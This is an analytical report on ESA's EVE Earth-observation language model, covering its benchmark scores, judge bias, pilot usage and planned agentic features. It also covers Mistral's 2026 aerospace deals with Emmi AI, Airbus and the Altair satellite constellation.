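EVE-Instruct came last of the seven models on questions with documents, where GPT-4.1 scored 86.7 and Mistral's own Medium 3.1 scored 86.4. On hallucination detection, two of OpenAI's cheaper models clearly beat it: GPT-5 nano, with 90.9, and the open-weight GPT OSS, with 89.9. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have given EVE-Instruct good factual knowledge but improved its ability to read a document carefully or notice a mistake less.

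An organisation might still prefer EVE-Instruct because it is easy to run. It needs about 55 gigabytes of memory, according to FriendliAI's *EVE-Instruct*, which reproduces the developers' description of the model. The model therefore fits on a single 80-gigabyte A100, the kind of processor ESA had in mind for ASK ESA.

### General skills

EVE-Instruct also did slightly better than its parent model on general tests, averaging 74.0 against 72.2. The largest gain was in mathematics and reasoning, from 50.8 to 54.9, followed by use of software tools, from 87.9 to 90.9. Coding, general knowledge, instruction following and chat quality each rose by about one point.

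Three of these six categories use Mistral's private tests, which nobody else can repeat, but the average also rises on the other three, from 58.0 to 60.1. Scores fell slightly on a few individual tests, including two of factual recall, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, each by less than a point.

The replay text preserved the model's old skills, and some of them improved for unclear reasons. The model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 26.7 to 35.2. The specialist text seems unlikely to have caused this, and the general text and Mistral's preference training are more likely causes. The team could have tested this by training a version with the same general text and preference stage but without the specialist text. That version would also have shown how much of the gain on the Earth-observation tests came from the specialist text.

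### How far to trust the scores

Atrio and colleagues claim that EVE-Instruct beats comparable models on their benchmarks. The multiple-choice results support this fairly well, since scoring them takes no subjective judgment, but the team that trained the model also made the test. In the earlier slides, the team planned about 5,000 human-written samples "for evaluation and synthetic generation". If the test questions also served as patterns for the training questions, EVE-Instruct had an advantage over the other models. The team may have kept the two sets apart, but the paper describes no check for overlap.

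Language models drafted some of the test items, so the description "manually created" overstates how much of the work people did. Expert review probably caught most factual mistakes, but it is less likely to have changed the kind of question asked. Models tend to write questions with a tidy answer that is easy to find in the literature, while a scientist at work is more likely to ask why two sensors disagree about the same field.

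Nobody has published the error rate of the answer key, which matters when a model gets 96% of the questions right. An example in the scoring guide asks which of four bands of the Sentinel-2 satellite have a resolution of 10 metres and marks three as correct, but all four do. A model that selected all four would score zero for exact match. The developers may have made up the example for the guide, but if even 2% of the real items had such mistakes, they would account for more than half of EVE-Instruct's errors on the questions with one right answer.

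An AI judge may favour answers that resemble its own. The four judges were Mistral Large 3, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 235B, and models from all four families had generated training text for EVE-Instruct. To test for this bias, the team repeated the marking with two judges from families that were not used in the training, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Claude and Gemini both ranked EVE-Instruct first on open questions without documents, but only just ahead of Qwen3. Claude scored them 83.2 and 82.8, and Gemini 90.2 and 88.9. On questions with documents, the two judges disagreed about which model was better. Claude gave Qwen3 69.1 and EVE-Instruct 61.8, while Gemini gave EVE-Instruct 72.4 and Qwen3 64.6. The authors conclude that the rankings are nearly identical to the first panel's and that the panel had no systematic bias. That conclusion is too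 generous. They report an average place of 1.13 for EVE-Instruct over the four new scores, but it came first three times and third once, an average of 1.5. Qwen3's average is 1.75. The new scores give some reassurance about bias, but they leave the two models close together.

The win rates are consistent with this. On open questions without documents, EVE-Instruct's win rate was 51.7% against Mistral Small 3.2, the model it was built from, 50.9% against Gemma and 50.7% against Qwen3. All three leads are negligible by the project's guide, and a user who asked the old and new models the same general question would often have no preference. With documents, EVE-Instruct had a real lead over Mistral Small 3.2, winning 57.3% of the time, and the rate was almost the same with both outside judges. EVE-Instruct is not the best model at this task, but its training made it noticeably better than Mistral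 Small 3.2.

The team's tests also had gaps. The paper gives no scores for the refusal test described in the scoring guide, in which the documents do not contain the answer and the model should say so. ESA's staff had wanted ASK ESA to do the same. The paper has no scores for human experts either, and the team acknowledges that its human evaluation was limited. The team also did not test the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4.1, one of the two models that ranked above EVE-Instruct, dates from April 2025. The team used Mistral Large 3 to write training text and mark answers, but did not test it as a competitor. The scores show that a small model can come close to the large models of 2025 on this subject, but not how far it is behind the best models now.

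### Publication and release

The July 2026 version of the paper, in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, gives the same scores as the preprint that Atrio and colleagues posted in April. The preprint already included the additional work with Claude and Gemini.

The hosting company Featherless, in *EVE-Instruct* (2026), lists the model as published on 16 February 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. *EVE*, an article on ESA Φ-lab's website, confirms that the code, the test set and parts of the training data are also available. Anyone can therefore repeat the Earth-observation tests or fine-tune the model further.

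The training is difficult to repeat. The team could not release Wiley's 1.1 billion tokens, and it held back another 1.4 billion from open-access sources because of their licences. It also used an internal training framework.

No group outside the project appears to have published an evaluation of EVE-Instruct by early December 2026. Companies that host the model mostly repeat the developers' figures. An outside team could run a useful test on a small budget by writing a few hundred new questions from papers published after the model was trained and having specialists mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

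### Satellite communications and SatcomLLM

The team also tested EVE-Instruct on telecommunications, for which it had no special training. On a multiple-choice test it scored 75.7, compared with 74.6 for Llama 4 Scout, the next best, and 72.6 for the model it was built from. On open questions about satellite communications it scored 81.3, above the original model's 76.5 but below Qwen3's 83.0. The Earth-observation training evidently did no harm in this related field and may have helped a little.

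ESA has a separate project for that field, which Pi School also leads, with the Italian engineering company RINA. ESA pays for it through its telecommunications programme, ARTES. ESA's *SatcomLLM* describes the project as a way to reduce dependence on suppliers outside Europe, but the models are versions of Llama, from the American company Meta, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained them on questions and answers derived from about 160,000 documents, using LoRA, the method that EVE's developers had rejected.

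The gains are modest. ESA-SCEVA's *llama3-satcom-70b* reports that the larger model scored 88.1 on multiple-choice questions about satellite communications, compared with 87.7 for the original Llama. On open questions, its score rose from 87.4 to 90.8, with a win rate of 51.0%. On EVE's multiple-choice questions, it scored 86.6, compared with 85.3 for the original Llama. The small gains do not show that LoRA is the worse method, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama was a stronger model to begin with and had less room to improve.

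ESA scheduled a public webinar on the results for 25 September 2026, two days after it announced the letter of intent with Mistral. In the programme, *How to build and train a private satellite communication-specific Large Language Model*, ESA offered to show companies from its member states how to adapt a Llama model to their own confidential documents.

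## What happened when 350 people were given EVE

The benchmark scores are for EVE-Instruct, the language model. The EVE chat service also relies on a search system, a checking procedure and rented servers. The project piloted the whole service from September 2025 to March 2026, and 350 people enrolled.

### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks how radar satellites map floods and then types, "Does that work in forests?" As in ASK ESA, the follow-up is first rewritten as a standalone question. EVE-Instruct does this, perhaps producing "Can satellite radar detect flood water under a forest canopy?" Its prompt contains the previous question and answer in full, plus a summary of everything before them. Atrio and colleagues limit the summary to 5,000 tokens, so it may omit some early details of a long conversation.

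The system then searches about 365,000 documents, including open-access papers, Wiley publications, ESA documents and private collections. The team split them into passages of about 512 words, twice as long as ASK ESA's. The splitting program divides each document by section, then by paragraph or sentence, and keeps formulas and tables intact.

This produced 4.2 million embeddings, which the team compressed by storing a single bit for each number, which in effect records whether it is positive or negative. For example, (0.9, −0.1, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 1). This crude method made searches 67% to 99% faster in the team's tests.

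A search by embedding may also return passages on using radar to measure the amount of wood in a forest, since they share most of the question's subject. The system therefore fetches twice as many passages as it needs from each collection, and a second model, Qwen3-Reranker-4B, reorders them. An embedding represents a passage before anyone has asked a question, whereas the re-ranker reads the question and the passage together and can judge whether the passage answers it. Re-ranking is too slow for millions of passages but practical for 20.

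EVE-Instruct writes its answer from the best passages, which can take up to 7,000 tokens of the prompt (roughly ten passages). A side panel shows these passages to the user, who can remove any that look irrelevant.

### Choosing the search model

The team compared INDUS, an embedding model trained on scientific text, with Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a general-purpose embedding model. A language model wrote test questions from the document collection and marked the text that answered each one. Recall is the share of the marked text that appears in the ten passages returned. If the marked text is 100 words long and the passages contain 85 of those words, recall is 85%. Precision is the share of the returned text that is marked.

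| Embedding model (compressed) | Words per passage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 512 | 85.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 1,024 | 87.6% | 2.2% |
| INDUS (better version) | 512 | 73.2% | 2.7% |
| INDUS (better version) | 1,024 | 73.5% | 1.8% |

Without compression, recall with 512-word passages was 85.3% for Qwen's model and 77.0% for INDUS. Compression barely reduced recall for Qwen's model but lowered it by nearly four points for INDUS. The general model's higher recall in both cases fits a little awkwardly with the project's premise that specialist training is valuable, though Qwen's model is also newer and much larger. Longer passages gave slightly better recall, but users who tried both in the chat preferred the shorter ones, so the team kept those.

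Qwen's re-ranker also improved the search, raising the mean reciprocal rank from 62.6% to 69.3%, while INDUS's lowered it to 60.1%. This measure is the average score across questions, where a question scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Atrio and colleagues also report that, with Qwen's re-ranker, 65.1% of questions had a relevant passage in the top ten. The 69.3% and 65.1% figures cannot both be right as defined, because the other 34.9% of questions would score zero and the mean reciprocal rank could not exceed 65.1%. The 65.1% is probably the share of all relevant passages that the search found.

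Precision is low. Ten passages contain about 5,100 words, of which only about 150 are marked as relevant. Some of the rest may be useful background, but EVE-Instruct still has to find the right few sentences, and answering from documents was the task on which it compared worst with larger models. Recall is likely to be lower in real use than in the test, because every test question had an answer in the collection and people do not phrase their questions like a model that has just read the answer.

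### A model that checks its own work

After writing a draft, EVE-Instruct checks it and labels it hallucinated or not, giving a reason. For example, a draft might contain the false claim that the European satellite Sentinel-1 can detect water under any forest. Sentinel-1's radar has a wavelength of about 6 centimetres, and dense foliage scatters much of its signal. Radar with a wavelength of about 24 centimetres penetrates foliage better.

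If EVE-Instruct flags the draft, the system uses the reason for the flag to write a new query, such as "radar wavelength for detecting floods under dense forest", and searches again. The model criticises the draft using both the old and new passages and writes a revised answer. It then ranks the two versions on factual accuracy and supporting evidence, and the system keeps the higher-ranked one.

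The second search is the strongest part of this design because it can supply evidence that the model lacked when it wrote the draft. But it runs only if the model flags a possible error in the draft. If EVE-Instruct learned something false about Sentinel-1 in training, it may well repeat the error in the draft and then fail to flag it. Its F1 score of 84.7 on the benchmark's hallucination test was well short of perfect, and its own errors may be harder for it to detect than those in a prepared test.

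The check can also pass an answer that agrees with its source but doesn't fit the question. For example, a user might ask about floods in a rainforest and get an answer based on a paper in which Sentinel-1 detected flood water in a leafless winter wood. The check can also flag a correct answer by mistake, and the system may then replace that answer with a worse one. The final ranking should prevent some of these mistakes, but the same model does the ranking. A checker from another model family would be less likely to make the same mistakes as EVE-Instruct, though it would add cost and perhaps delay.

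Atrio and colleagues do not report how often the check flagged an answer in the pilot, or how often the revision was better. It is also unclear whether users saw answers before or after the check. According to EVE's software documentation, hallucination detection is a separate workflow from writing the answer, and the chat displays text while the model is still writing it, before a complete answer could have been checked. For the version now open to the public, ESA (2026) describes the check as a way to catch content that needs revising or filtering before users see it.

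### Who took part and how much they used it

The first phase was originally meant to involve 200 experts from ESA and authorised outside researchers, according to Research Information's *Space Agency’s AI model will train on Wiley research*. Of the 350 people who enrolled, 38% came from academia and research, 29% from industry, 11% from space and Earth-observation agencies and 6% from government. Another 13.5% were students or had no affiliation. About 61% described themselves as experts in Earth observation or very familiar with it, and 17% had little familiarity with it.

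About 39 participants came from the agencies, and not all of them necessarily worked for ESA. The pilot therefore mainly tested EVE with outside specialists, and it shows little about how useful EVE would be to ESA's own staff.

Participants sent 2,622 messages in 1,424 conversations, an average of fewer than two messages per conversation. Each participant sent an average of about 7.5 messages during the pilot, or roughly one a month. Atrio and colleagues describe a system "supporting 350 users", but they do not report how many of the 350 sent any messages.

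Use was heaviest at the start. There were 943 messages in September, more than a third of the total. By March the monthly number had fallen to 68, a drop of 93%. Either month may have been incomplete, since the team describes the pilot as lasting six months but its dates fall in seven calendar months.

EVE searched its documents in 87% of interactions. The table shows how use was distributed among the collections.

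| Collection | Share of use |
|---|---|
| Wiley publications | 42.7% |
| EVE's open-access collection | 40.3% |
| ESA documents | 7.3% |
| Wikipedia articles on Earth observation | 5.3% |
| Users' own documents | 4.4% |

Wiley's licensed text evidently contributed a lot. The small share for ESA's documents could reflect the size of the collection or the default settings as much as what people wanted to know. One document came up 380 times, equivalent to about one message in seven. It may be a good general introduction, or the search may return it too readily.

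Participants uploaded only 40 documents, perhaps partly because of concerns about confidentiality. ESA Φ-lab's *Privacy Policy* (2026) names Pi School and Imperative Space, not ESA, as responsible for users' personal data. It lets them use that data, including what people type and upload, to improve the service and conduct research. An engineer would have had good reason not to upload a contractor's test report.

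### Slow answers and failed calls

An answer took 15.6 seconds on average, and the first word appeared after 12.8 seconds. Computing the question's embedding, searching and re-ranking took at most 4.4 seconds of that. The team does not break down the rest, but rewriting the question requires an extra call to the model. A researcher might accept a 13-second wait for a good literature summary, but that is a long time to wait for a definition.

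Reliability was a bigger problem. In a sample of 245 messages from the last phase of the pilot, 188 calls to the language model succeeded and 57, or 23%, failed. Searches succeeded for 211 messages and re-ranking for 220. The search figure may exaggerate the failures, because EVE searched for only about 86% of messages, and 211 is 86% of 245. This can't explain the failed model calls, since every answer needs the model.

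A user could still get an answer after a failed call. The interface could retry, and the example configuration in EVE's *Local Setup* guide sets a 13-second timeout for the model and lists Mistral's service as a fallback. If the pilot used similar settings, a general Mistral model may have answered some of the questions that participants thought were going to EVE-Instruct.

The main model was French but ran on RunPod, an American cloud company. RunPod supplied between one and 30 workers, depending on demand, on Nvidia A100 and H100 processors. Amazon's cloud held the user accounts and chat histories and ran the backend and the website. The guide's example settings send embedding and re-ranking to another outside company, DeepInfra, with SiliconFlow as a backup.

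### Why did people stop?

Atrio and colleagues describe the pilot as exploratory. They encouraged people to test EVE on a wide range of questions, without making it part of their daily work, and they consider the decline consistent with that. They conclude that EVE is a "high-potential" research assistant with "limited operational maturity". By their account, participants liked the idea of specialised models for ESA's scientific and engineering work, but the pilot exposed weaknesses in EVE's knowledge, factual reliability and interaction with users.

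The less favourable explanation is that people tried EVE, found it no better than the tools they already had, and stopped using it. Many of them could presumably use a general chatbot with web search. In the benchmark's direct comparisons, judges barely preferred EVE-Instruct's answers to the original Mistral model's on questions without documents. Specialists who already had a good general assistant may therefore have seen little reason to switch. Slow responses and occasional failures would have made them even less likely to do so.

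The two explanations are compatible, but the paper's explanation accounts better for the September peak than for the low level in March. If the pilot ran for all of March, that month's 68 messages could have come from at most three people asking one question every working day. If it ended halfway through the month, the limit is about six. Very few people can have come to rely on EVE, even though most participants were in its target audience.

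ESA reported in January 2025 that ASK ESA had 50 users a day, whereas EVE's participants sent about 13 messages a day in total. ESA's count may be too high, and it covered several prototypes. But ASK ESA searched internal documents that its users needed for their jobs and that no outside chatbot could read, while EVE mostly searched scientific literature, which many other tools can search.

The project probably already has the data to settle much of this. It logs every action in the interface, and an internal dashboard tracks usage, feedback and clicks on documents. The most useful figure would be the number of people active each month, because the 68 messages in March could have come from five regular users or from 60 people who sent about one each. Enrolment dates would also help, since usage would be expected to peak in September if everyone was admitted then. The team could also check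 whether people who met an error or a long wait left sooner than others, which would indicate whether better servers would have kept them.

The logs do not record where people went instead of using EVE. The team sent questionnaires to all participants and interviewed some of them, but the paper does not report satisfaction scores or how many participants would use EVE again.

### The public launch

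EVE launched later than planned. Atrio and colleagues first aimed for early 2026. Atrio, Lopez and colleagues then promised the second quarter in *EVE is the first open-source, end-to-end initiative*. On 8 October 2026, ESA announced that EVE was open to all interested users, now including journalists, policymakers and the general public as well as researchers.

This change of audience is sensible. A journalist who wants to know how satellites measure methane has less need for the newest or most specialised knowledge than the experts in the pilot, and more need for a clear explanation with sources. But a journalist is also less able to notice a mistake. ESA has not published usage figures since the launch or reported whether the failure rate has improved.

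The Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany announced in *Helmholtz Blablador Hosts EVE* (2026) that it was also running EVE-Instruct on its Blablador service, in a collaboration with Pi School. Researchers can therefore use the model on publicly funded European computers, though this doesn't show that many of them do.

### Towards a version that handles satellite images

EVE entered a second development phase in September 2026. ESA plans for it to retrieve and analyse Earth-observation data, carry out multi-step tasks and, in 2027, search for and display satellite images. The plans also include weather reports and numerical models.

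The planned version uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a language model to call outside programs. Finding an image is largely a text task. If a user asks for a clear view of Valencia in October, the model can turn that into a place, a date range and a maximum cloud cover, and send the request to an image archive. EVE can't yet interpret the image itself, because it currently handles only text.

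Φ-lab has already built prototypes. *Building Connected Earth Observation Ecosystems with Agentic AI using EVE* (Gmelich Meijling, D'Ercole and colleagues, 2026) describes one that connects EVE to the EO Dashboard, a website where ESA, NASA and the Japanese space agency JAXA publish environmental indicators. At a workshop in Alabama in May, participants built their own chains of tools with EVE (ESA Φ-lab, *EVE at the ESA–NASA Workshop (Huntsville, USA)*, 2026).

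A larger prototype has a supervisor agent that passes parts of a request to specialised agents, each with its own tools. D'Ercole, Gmelich Meijling and colleagues tested it on 103 tasks in *Enabling Agentic capabilities in Earth Observation using EVE* (2026). Of these, 37 required one correct tool call, 18 required a series of calls to one service, and 26 required a combination of services. The other 22 were questions outside EVE's field, which the prototype was supposed to decline without calling any tool. Three small language models scored each attempt 0, 1 or 2.

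The system was most reliable at finding text, and EVE-Instruct beat the other models tested at searching ESA's science strategy and a preprint archive. All the models did worst at downloading satellite images and computing with maps, the abilities the new version needs most.

One of their sample requests shows that an agent could make the correct series of tool calls, get no error message, and still compare the wrong data. The user wants to extend a story about the fall in nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from traffic, during the COVID-19 lockdowns. The suggested solution has the agent download Sentinel-2 images and compare "visual or NO₂-related differences". But Sentinel-2 is an optical satellite for observing land and coasts, while Sentinel-5P is designed to measure nitrogen dioxide in the air.

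The public first saw the image search through two humanoid robots from the company Frank Reply. In ESA Φ-lab's *Exploring EVE with two new humanoid robots*, published the day ESA announced the letter of intent, a robot called Ameca takes spoken requests for satellite images while a screen shows each search and tool call. The other, Frankie, discusses vegetation using the NDVI, an index of plant cover. The index is the difference between the near-infrared and red light the ground reflects, divided by their sum. A healthy crop that reflects 50% of the near-infrared light and 8% of the red scores 0.72, while bare soil usually scores below 0.2.

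## Mistral's move into aerospace in 2026

ESA's assistants and EVE all use Mistral's language models. In the four months before the letter of intent, Mistral also bought a company that simulates physics, signed an agreement with Airbus and joined a project to run AI on satellites.

### Emmi AI and the engineering product

On 19 May 2026, Emmi AI (2026) announced that Mistral was buying it. Emmi, from Linz in Austria, makes models that predict physical behaviour such as airflow and heat. According to The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF*, it grew out of Johannes Kepler University in Linz and the AI company NXAI in December 2024. Emmi's team of more than 30 joined Mistral, which made Linz one of its offices.

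The companies did not disclose the price, but sources told French Tech Journal that it was close to €300 million in cash and stock (*Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid*). That would be about 20 times the €15 million Emmi had raised in 2025, and nearly €10 million per team member.

On 28 May, at its first annual conference, Mistral launched Mistral for Industrial Engineering, which combines Emmi's physics models with language models and agents. For example, an engineer might want a wing with less drag and the same lift. An agent could read the requirements, propose 500 shapes and send them to the physics model, which would predict the airflow around each. The engineer would then run full simulations of the best few.

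The Next Web lists Airbus, BMW, the electricity company EDF and the shipping group CMA CGM as launch customers, but says Mistral did not disclose contract values or how widely the companies would use the product.

### How a model can stand in for a simulation

Engineers usually calculate airflow with computational fluid dynamics (CFD). The software divides the air around an aircraft into millions of cells and solves equations for the pressure and speed in each. Every cell affects its neighbours, so the software recalculates them all, sometimes thousands of times, until the values settle. Each design takes hours to weeks to compute, according to Mistral (2026), and changing the wing shape requires a new run.

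A learned model, or surrogate, skips the repeated corrections. It trains on many shapes, each paired with its finished simulation, and can then predict the pressures on a new shape in seconds on a single processor. But it doesn't solve the equations, so it may produce an airflow that looks plausible but is wrong. Mistral reserves conventional software for verification and unusual cases.

Emmi's best-known model is AB-UPT (Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer). It uses the same general type of network as a language model, but works with points in space instead of tokens. If 3 million points on an aircraft's surface all exchanged information with one another, each round would take 9 trillion comparisons. AB-UPT reduces this to about 24 billion by choosing about 8,000 of the points as anchors. The anchors exchange information among themselves, and every other point receives information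 only from the anchors. The model treats the surrounding air similarly.

*AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (Alkin, Kurle and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 1,698 simulations of airliners, all variants of a NASA reference design with different wings and fuselages. Training used 80% of the simulations, and the final test used another 10%. AB-UPT predicts the pressure and friction at each point on the surface, and adding up the forces gives the aircraft's lift and drag. The largest error in either force was 2%. Training took about a day on one processor, and predicting lift and drag from an ordinary design file took 0.6 seconds.

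However, the 2% and 0.6-second figures come from different set-ups. For the 2% result, AB-UPT received surface points that the conventional simulation had packed closely around features such as shock waves. Those points are not available for a new design until the simulation has been run. When the team gave the same model evenly spaced points, its predictions became much worse, so they trained a version for such points, which again predicted lift and drag well.

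### How accurate are the predictions?

Lift and drag are totals for the whole aircraft, so errors in different places can cancel out. AB-UPT's average error for surface friction was about 13%, far larger than its error for the total forces. Zafar (2026), in *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations of Wing and Aircraft*, warns that good overall scores can hide local errors in shock waves and wakes in flight near the speed of sound. Zafar suggests starting a conventional solver from the learned model's prediction, so that the solver corrects the errors and needs less computation.

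The best outside evidence is about cars. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a project of MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, compared 11 models on 1,154 car designs. AB-UPT came first, with an error of 13.6% in surface pressure.

Alkin and colleagues had reported an error of 0.014% for cars, about a thousand times smaller, but mostly because the two teams divided their errors by different pressures. Emmi's average error was about 6.5 pascals, and its percentages fit only if the team divided by the full pressure of the air, about 101,000 pascals. CarBench divided by the pressure differences that the car's motion causes, which are typically a few hundred pascals. At normal air density, AB-UPT's average error in CarBench was about 13 pascals, twice Emmi's figure. CarBench's percentage is more useful because still air pushes on a car equally from all sides and adds nothing to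 its drag.

AB-UPT's first place also depended on trained weights its developers supplied. When Elrefaie and colleagues retrained it from scratch on the benchmark's training data, its error rose to 15.4%, slightly higher than that of two versions of Transolver, a rival model.

Unfamiliar shapes are a bigger problem. Transolver's error was 15% on kinds of car it had trained on. When it trained only on estates and notchbacks (cars with a separate boot), its error was 49% on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The team did not repeat this experiment with AB-UPT, but Emmi's aircraft test had a related weakness. A single model for both test speeds, Mach 0.5 and Mach 0.85, did no better than separate models, so the team trained one for each.

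BMW, one of Mistral's launch customers, contributed to *Ground-Wing* (Cenzato, Karch and colleagues, 2026) with researchers at Nvidia and RWTH Aachen University. The paper judges current learned models unsatisfactory for high-performance motorsport. It introduces a new test built around a front wing close to the ground and evaluates six models, including AB-UPT.

For ESA, airflow matters most for rockets and capsules returning through the atmosphere. A satellite in orbit meets hardly any air, and its engineers worry more about heat and vibration. Mistral lists thermal and structural analysis among its aerospace uses and expects the same class of model to work there after retraining. But Mistral's *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry* (2026) covers research on wings, cars, fusion plasma and industrial flows of particles. ESA would need simulations of spacecraft to train a model,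 and its contractors probably hold many. It might not need very many, since AB-UPT still predicted lift well in the airliner test after training on just 56 simulations, although these were all of variants of one design.

### The Airbus agreement

Airbus (2026) announced its agreement with Mistral on 28 May, the day of the product launch. Airbus is buying licences for all of Mistral's products to use in its commercial aircraft, helicopter, defence and space businesses. It also gets access to Mistral's leading researchers and some influence over what Mistral develops next, which downloading an open-weight model does not provide.

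The two companies identified four areas of work:

- **Documents:** automating the production of technical documents for commercial aircraft and helicopters.
- **Design:** using AI-driven simulation to improve parts, and helping engineers during development, testing and certification.
- **On-board models:** running AI on aircraft and spacecraft, for example to recognise objects automatically.
- **Defence:** investigating cyberattacks and assisting programmers on military projects.

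Airbus described these as potential areas and said work had begun in some of them, but did not specify which. The companies are still "exploring" the on-board models, the only item that mentions spacecraft. Dubois reports in *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* that Pooja Narayan, Airbus's head of fast-track AI projects, expects progress on maintenance documents and on assistance for pilots in flight.

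Airbus may run the models on its own premises, in clouds it trusts, or "wherever it makes sense". For defence, however, Airbus specifies highly secure on-premises systems. Quartz (2026) describes some of these as air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks.

In November, La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026) reported that Airbus was extending the cooperation to cybersecurity. The May agreement already covered cyber investigation for defence, so the extension may concern Airbus's commercial security business. La Lettre links the story to Stormshield, a French maker of network security products, which supports this interpretation.

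### Altair and the case for analysing images in orbit

On 9 September, a week before ESA signed its letter, Loft Orbital and Marlan Space announced Altair-Next Gen at the International Space Summit in Paris. Loft operates satellites that customers can share, and Marlan is a space investor from the United Arab Emirates. They plan a constellation of 50 satellites, five times as many as in the original Altair project, with optical, radar and other sensors. According to Via Satellite's *Loft Orbital, Marlan Space to Build AI Constellation*, their joint venture Orbitworks will produce the satellites in Abu Dhabi, the American company BlackSky will provide some of the optical satellites, and the French company MaiaSpace is the preferred launch provider. Orbitworks had the first ten in production and planned to begin launching them in October.

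Mistral is a member of the consortium, and the partners intend to run its models on the satellites, according to tbreak, citing the Emirati news agency WAM. Customers will also be able to choose models from other suppliers in an application store. Via Satellite does not name ESA among the partners.

The satellites will analyse images in orbit and send down the results. Suppose a satellite takes an image of a port measuring 20,000 by 20,000 pixels, with four colour bands at two bytes each. The image takes up 3.2 gigabytes, and a radio link of 400 megabits per second needs 64 seconds to send it. A satellite in low orbit passes over a ground station in about ten minutes, long enough to send nine such images. A message giving the positions of three ships fits into a kilobyte.

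The small message also shortens the wait. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and may travel a long way before it reaches a ground station. It can send a kilobyte immediately over a slow link through other satellites, but sending the full image that way would take far too long. The consortium's promise of alerts within seconds is therefore plausible, but only if the time is counted from when a satellite takes the picture.

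The wait for a satellite to arrive may be much longer. Hoban (2026) writes in the consortium's announcement, *World's Largest AI Infrastructure in Space*, that one of the 50 satellites will always be close to an event. But if the satellites are evenly spread, each would cover about 10 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Europe. The nearest satellite may also carry the wrong sensor, such as a camera when the port is under cloud.

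### What a satellite can run

Power is the first constraint. A small satellite may have only a few hundred watts for all its equipment. In many orbits, it spends about a third of its time in the Earth's shadow, running on batteries. A single Nvidia A100, the processor ESA had in mind for ASK ESA, can use up to 400 watts.

Almost all of that power turns into heat, which is harder to get rid of in space because there is no air to carry it away, so the satellite has to radiate it. A surface radiates power equal to its area × its emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin. Emissivity measures how readily the surface gives off heat, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 300 kelvin (27°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, a square metre radiates about 410 watts. One A100 would therefore need about a square metre of radiator, and more if sunlight warmed the radiator. Satellite builders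 use processors that draw less power or run the demanding ones in short bursts.

Memory limits which models a small satellite can run. Mistral's Large 4, at about a terabyte, is too large. A model with three billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, needs only 1.5 gigabytes, but even a model of that size is slow to replace after launch. Sending a new version over an uplink of one megabit per second takes 12,000 seconds, or 20 ten-minute passes.

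A small model can still be useful, particularly if it only has to recognise ships or smoke. According to Hoban, Loft has already run a vision-language model on a satellite in a project with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Such a model can interpret images and take instructions in ordinary words. But if the model misses a ship and the satellite deletes the image, nobody on the ground can find the mistake. Scientists also reprocess old measurements when their methods improve, so they need the original data. On-board analysis is better suited to wildfire alerts than to the long climate records that many of ESA's missions supply.

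### Who is paying for Altair?

Every account of the project mentions $1 billion, but they differ on what it is. Hoban calls it an "investment in France" by a consortium led by Marlan and Loft. Loft Orbital's *$1 Billion Program Will Build the World's Largest AI Satellite Infrastructure* (2026) calls it a programme. Sommazi's *Loft Orbital signe un contrat pour la fabrication de satellites dotés d'IA* (2026) describes a contract that Loft has signed with Marlan.

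Pixel Magazine's *Constelação Altair* (2026) compares more versions. It says that the news site Sifted reported a contract of that value between Marlan and Loft, Bloomberg reported that a consortium intended to invest the money, and Space Intel Report named Royal Group of Abu Dhabi as the source of the money. Loft would earn money from a contract but may have to contribute to an investment.

Most of the money probably comes from Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC agreed to buy 80% of Marlan the day before the announcement, and Hoban credits the Emirates with the project's capital and manufacturing. The French side of the "investment in France" consists of European suppliers and a French company that will hold the satellites. If the $1 billion covers all 50 satellites, that is $20 million each, possibly including launch and ground equipment. None of these accounts attributes any of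 the money to Mistral.

### Mistral's own data centres

Customers without suitable computers can rent Mistral's. At its May conference, Mistral announced a 10-megawatt data centre at Les Ulis, south-west of Paris, which it planned to open in the third quarter of 2026. The site is for running finished models for customers (inference) rather than training new ones. Mistral expects it to provide direct control over capacity and reduce the risk of a computing shortage.

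Ten megawatts is small by the standards of the largest AI companies but large for a customer like ESA. If each processor needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site can power 5,000 processors. At eight processors per copy, it could run roughly 600 copies of Large 4, each answering many users at once.

Mistral also borrowed $830 million in 2026 to build a data centre near Paris, according to The Next Web, which does not name the site. The sum seems high for the 10-megawatt site at Les Ulis, so the loan is probably for a larger one. In February, Mistral had bought Koyeb, a start-up whose software runs customers' programs in the cloud. French Tech Journal estimates that Mistral paid about €24 million, less than a tenth of the reported price of Emmi.

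Mistral aims for 200 megawatts of computing capacity by 2027, according to the trade website Tech Jacks Solutions, which also found that reports disagree about the locations and the investment. Les Ulis would supply 5% of that capacity.

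## What the letter of intent says and what it commits the parties to

Aschbacher and Mensch signed the letter of intent a week after the Altair announcement. ESA does not appear to have published the letter, and its announcement of 23 September does not link to the text, so outsiders have only a short summary and a quotation from each signatory.

### The areas of work

ESA names three areas for the cooperation but gives no examples of new work, so the last column of this table is only a plausible reading.

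| Area | Existing tools that ESA names | What the partners might explore |
|---|---|---|
| Earth observation and engineering | EVE and Orbit | Connecting EVE to more satellite data, or Orbit to Mistral's physics models |
| Advanced AI capabilities for space | None | Running models on satellites |
| Skills and knowledge development | None | Training courses for ESA's engineers |

EVE, Orbit and ASK ESA all existed before the letter. It isn't clear whether ESA's GitLab pilot began before or after the signing.

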